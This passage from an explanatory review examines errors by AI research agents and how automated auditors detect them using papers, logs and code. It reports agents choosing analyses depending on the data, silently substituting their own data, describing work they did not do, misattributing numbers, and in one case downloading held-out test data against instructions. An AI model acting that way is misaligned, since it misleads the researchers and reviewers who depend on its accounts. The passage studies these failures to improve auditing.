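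Asking for a compelling finding encourages this kind of search, so the figures don't describe what happens when a user specifies the analysis. But agents also reach unsupported conclusions on real data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues altered datasets to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise. They applied the checks to OpenAI's Codex on 11 real datasets. On six, a positive conclusion was not well supported, even though a single run might have produced one. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

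Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses an advantage agents have over human analysts: a researcher can reset an agent and run it again. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.03. The correction works as follows:

- Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. This is cheap, and it separates the subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less from those where it gives a higher one.
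- Restart the agent with the original prompt on some subsamples of each kind, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
- Divide the rate at which it chooses the analysis on favourable data by its overall rate, and multiply the p-value by the result.

With no real effect, 3 percent of datasets would be favourable by luck. If the agent chooses the analysis on 60 percent of the favourable subsamples and 29 percent of the others, its overall rate is therefore 0.03 × 60 + 0.97 × 29, or about 30 percent. The ratio of the favourable rate to the overall rate is 2, so the corrected p-value is 0.06 instead of 0.03, which is no longer significant at the usual threshold. If an agent chooses the same analysis however the data look, the ratio is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

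In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5 percent. The agents' own attempts to correct for multiple tests did not, because the set of analyses they corrected for depended on the data.

How much correction an agent needs depends on the model and the task. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Agents therefore need to be rerun to check for this selection, even when they say they restrained their search.

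Replaying an agent many times is slow, since choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code. The method also assumes that the user wrote the prompt before looking at the data, and that the data consist of independent units, which excludes time series. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent implements its analysis correctly and describes it accurately. A system that replaces the supplied data with its own without reporting it, as both systems in the SPR experiment sometimes did, would violate this assumption.

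## Can an auditor find the errors from the paper, the logs and the code?

The automated auditor in the 2025 study was hardly better than guessing when it had only the finished paper. When it also had the trace logs and the code, it judged about three in four projects correctly, but it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. Studies from 2026 support keeping logs, although an auditor can still miss errors in badly organised logs and can't find errors the logs don't record.

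### The same projects with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap language model from 2025, as the auditor. For each of the four errors, they assembled 200 projects from the output of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Half of the projects contained the error, according to labels the researchers assigned by hand. Where an error was rare or absent, they planted it. For data leakage, for example, they rewrote a project's code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

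The auditor looked for one error at a time and answered yes or no, with an explanation. It always had the task description, the paper and a list of things to check, such as whether the system had tuned its settings on test data. In one of the two conditions, it also had the logs and code.

The true positive rate is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound projects that it flags. The formula for the F1 score is:

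- F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed errors)

With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 83 of the 100 projects with data leakage and 22 of the 100 without it. Its F1 was therefore 166 ÷ (166 + 22 + 17), or 0.81. An auditor that flagged every project would score 0.67, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

| Error | Auditor had | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
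|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | paper | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 0.61 |
| Benchmark selection | paper, logs, code | 72.5% | 87% | 42% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | paper | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 0.46 |
| Data leakage | paper, logs, code | 80.0% | 83% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | paper | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 0.45 |
| Metric misuse | paper, logs, code | 73.5% | 76% | 29% | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection bias | paper | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 0.41 |
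| Post-hoc selection bias | paper, logs, code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Overall | paper | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 0.48 |
| Overall | paper, logs, code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% | 0.75 |

Based on these results, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper from an AI scientist system and audit what they receive. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the published figures don't show how much each helped. Separate figures would be useful because some venues already look at code.

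### Was the paper-only condition a fair test?

Luo and colleagues say they changed the code and logs to plant data leakage, but they don't mention changing the paper. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no sign of the planted error, so an auditor with only the paper was bound to perform at about chance level. Real leakage may leave a clue in the paper, such as an implausibly high score. The researchers don't say whether they reran the altered code and updated the results. They also planted metric misuse but don't describe how, so the same problem may affect the result for metric misuse.

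Paper-only review also did poorly on benchmark selection and post-hoc selection bias, which the researchers don't list among the errors they had to plant. The study's design is therefore probably not the only reason paper-only review is weak. In a real example, the team behind the AI-written manuscript that passed review at an ICLR workshop found the overlap between training and test data by inspecting the code.

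The result for post-hoc selection bias may be unreliable because of the auditor's prompt. The version printed in the appendix describes this error at length but ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. This looks like a copying mistake and may exist only in the appendix, but if the auditor received that wording, it may sometimes have answered the wrong question. The prompt also tells the auditor to look for a test score well above the training and validation scores. Choosing the best of several similar runs usually produces a much smaller gap, about half a point in the earlier example with five candidates and 10,000 test strings.

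The reported significance levels don't match the table either. Luo and colleagues give p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four errors, using Fisher's exact test and a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For benchmark selection, the auditor was right about 115 of 200 projects with the paper alone and 145 of 200 with the paper, logs and code. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of roughly 0.002 before correction. The uncorrected values are about 0.001 for post-hoc selection bias, 10⁻⁶ for metric misuse and 10⁻¹² for data leakage, so only data leakage is as significant as reported. All four gains remain significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction. A test that paired the two verdicts on each project might give smaller values, but the paper doesn't report one.

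### Most flags could be false alarms

Half of the projects in the experiment were faulty, which makes the auditor's flags look more reliable than they would be if errors were less common. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-written papers and 100 of them contain a particular error. At the overall rates with logs and code:

- the auditor flags 78.3 percent of the 100 faulty papers, or about 78
- it also flags 30 percent of the 900 sound papers, or 270
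- the share of flags that are correct is 78 ÷ (78 + 270), or about 22 percent

With the paper alone, about 10.5 percent of flagged papers would contain the error, so the conference would learn almost nothing from a flag. The absence of a flag is more useful, because with logs and code, only about 3 percent of the papers the auditor passed would contain the error.

The true share of faulty projects is unknown, but it may be well above one in ten for post-hoc selection bias, because both systems let test scores influence their choices. If half the projects were faulty, about 72 percent of the flags would be correct. But a conference would presumably check for all four errors. If the false alarms were independent, about 77 percent of papers with none of these errors would receive at least one flag. A person would therefore need to check the auditor's evidence before anyone rejected a paper.

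Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that the researchers missed when they labelled the projects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) built 74 small research reports that were meant to be sound, and a GPT-5.6-Terra auditor flagged 12 of them. On inspection, eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Luo and colleagues don't report a similar check, so their auditor's true false positive rate could be below 30 percent.

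The false positive rate also depends on the auditor's instructions. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor flagged 68.7 percent of correct scientific programs when the prompt gave it the whole research problem, though each program solved only one step of it. When the prompt focused on that step, the figure fell to 36.0 percent, but the share of faulty programs flagged also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 percent. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding false positive rate.

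### Errors that nobody planted

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that agents made by themselves in more demanding work. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra then inspected each resulting paper with its code and logs, and answered questions about integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results.

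Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the paper described work that the agent had not done. Many had several of these faults. A reviewer with only the paper would have little chance of finding them, because they are mismatches between the paper and the records.

The test was strict, since a submission failed if it failed a single question. Some discrepancies were modest, such as a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320. With a pass mark of 90 percent of the questions, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. Results also varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

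The verdicts also depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Most of the unsupported results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were numbers from the agent's files that belonged to another experiment, metric or run. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 reported results without proper support, 47 of which were misattributed in this way. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated the share at 81 percent. One paper gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the number came from a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an error, or one run's result as the average of three. The remaining six numbers had no source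 in the files, but this doesn't prove that the agent invented them, because it may have calculated them without saving them.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the judge almost never recorded leakage from the test set. However, in the original count, Lee and colleagues list 23 submissions, or 17 percent of the total, that used held-out data during development. Far more submissions had misreported numbers.

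Searching the files for a reported number doesn't solve the problem, because a misattributed number is usually there. In the hand-labelled samples, a simple search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks whether a number comes from the right place:

- It takes each number from the paper together with the surrounding words, or with the row and column labels if the number is in a table.
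- It looks for the same value, allowing for rounding, in the files of results that the agent's programs produced.
- It measures how many words the number's context in the paper shares with the label of each matching entry.
- It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if the overlap in words is large enough and greater than for every decoy.

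One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

The program certified 85 results, and the annotators could trace 78 of them to the right source. But those 85 were only about 23 percent of all the results, and the annotators could trace most of the others too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the result, not evidence of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable results but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work best together. Both accepted 52 of the results that the researchers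 had not used to tune either method, and 51 of those were traceable.

Even a correctly traced number can come from a bad experiment. If a system tries 50 models and reports the best test score, that score is in the files under the right label. Dong found a similar limit in checks that trace numbers to their sources. They caught all 49 reports that didn't match their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. A language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. Rerunning the programs caught all but four of the 74 faulty reports. But these programs were small, and rerunning a long research project takes far more computing.

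### The organisation of the records matters

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code in a fixed structure. To test how well an auditor could use these records, they took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an average F1 of 96.5 percent over five rounds. Without the records, its F1 fell to 26.8 percent.

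This figure isn't comparable with the 0.75 in Luo and colleagues' 2025 study. Queen and colleagues altered only the claims in the report, so the correct answer was still in the records, and an honest report of a badly designed experiment would have passed. Luo and colleagues' auditor had to judge whether the research itself was sound. Queen and colleagues also used a much newer model as the auditor.

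The same auditor did less well with the records of two other systems, where the evidence was often scattered. The agent that wrote one report had used the validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and the report's warning about this was removed for the test. All three auditors that faced this alteration missed it, although the logs contained the evidence, spread across several experiments. The comparison favours the researchers' own product, and they designed and ran the test themselves. However, they checked afterwards that differences in the difficulty of the altered claims didn't explain the result.

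They also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper containing 36 planted ones. Four had only the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the records and an AI auditor to search them, and found an average of 3.5 each, still fewer than one in ten. The first group was not allowed to use any AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the records from that of AI help.

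An audit agent also used the records to find a real error. During a task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the system had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions. The agent identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers restored the state saved before that round, blocked the source and continued from there.

### Errors outside the logs

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. This can happen most easily when people choose which run to submit. A researcher could run an AI scientist system ten times and submit the best paper with complete and accurate logs that don't show the other nine runs. The team behind The AI Scientist v2 disclosed that it chose its workshop submissions from several runs, but a less candid team could leave this out.

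Logs can also be false. Luo and colleagues edited logs by hand to match the leakage they had planted, and a dishonest author could edit logs to hide leakage. A requirement to submit logs would therefore work better if the system's software saved them automatically, in a form the author couldn't change, and registered every run when it began.

### Disclosure rules and a proposed decision record

Much of the policy discussion in 2026 has concerned disclosure, which is a weaker requirement than submitting logs. According to the University of Göttingen's *Why AI transparency matters*, *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet* require authors to disclose their use of AI tools, and the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have introduced their own disclosure requirements. A *PLOS Medicine* editorial (2026) explains recent changes to its publisher's policies on AI use and disclosure. *Stay traceable*,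 the publisher Frontiers' advice to authors, goes further. It recommends keeping a version-controlled log of how AI contributed to each stage of the work and being ready to share it, though as best practice and not as a condition of submission.

The World Conferences on Research Integrity are trying to agree on a common disclosure standard. Their draft, WCRI (2026), calls for authors to disclose what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results, with lighter expectations for minor assistance. It also warns against using disclosure to police researchers, which is in tension with the active audits that Luo and colleagues want. Authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research needs a shared standard for AI disclosure* (2026) cites studies in which disclosing generative AI use reduced trust in the work.

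In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that scientists must oversee these agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer for the results. Pennock leaves the duty to audit the agents as a topic for future research.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* in December, Trattner (2026) objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that other people can check those choices. The record would be more detailed than a disclosure, and a reviewer could read it far more quickly than thousands of lines of logs. But a short record has to omit something, and it would expose post-hoc selection bias only if it included the attempts that the researchers discarded.
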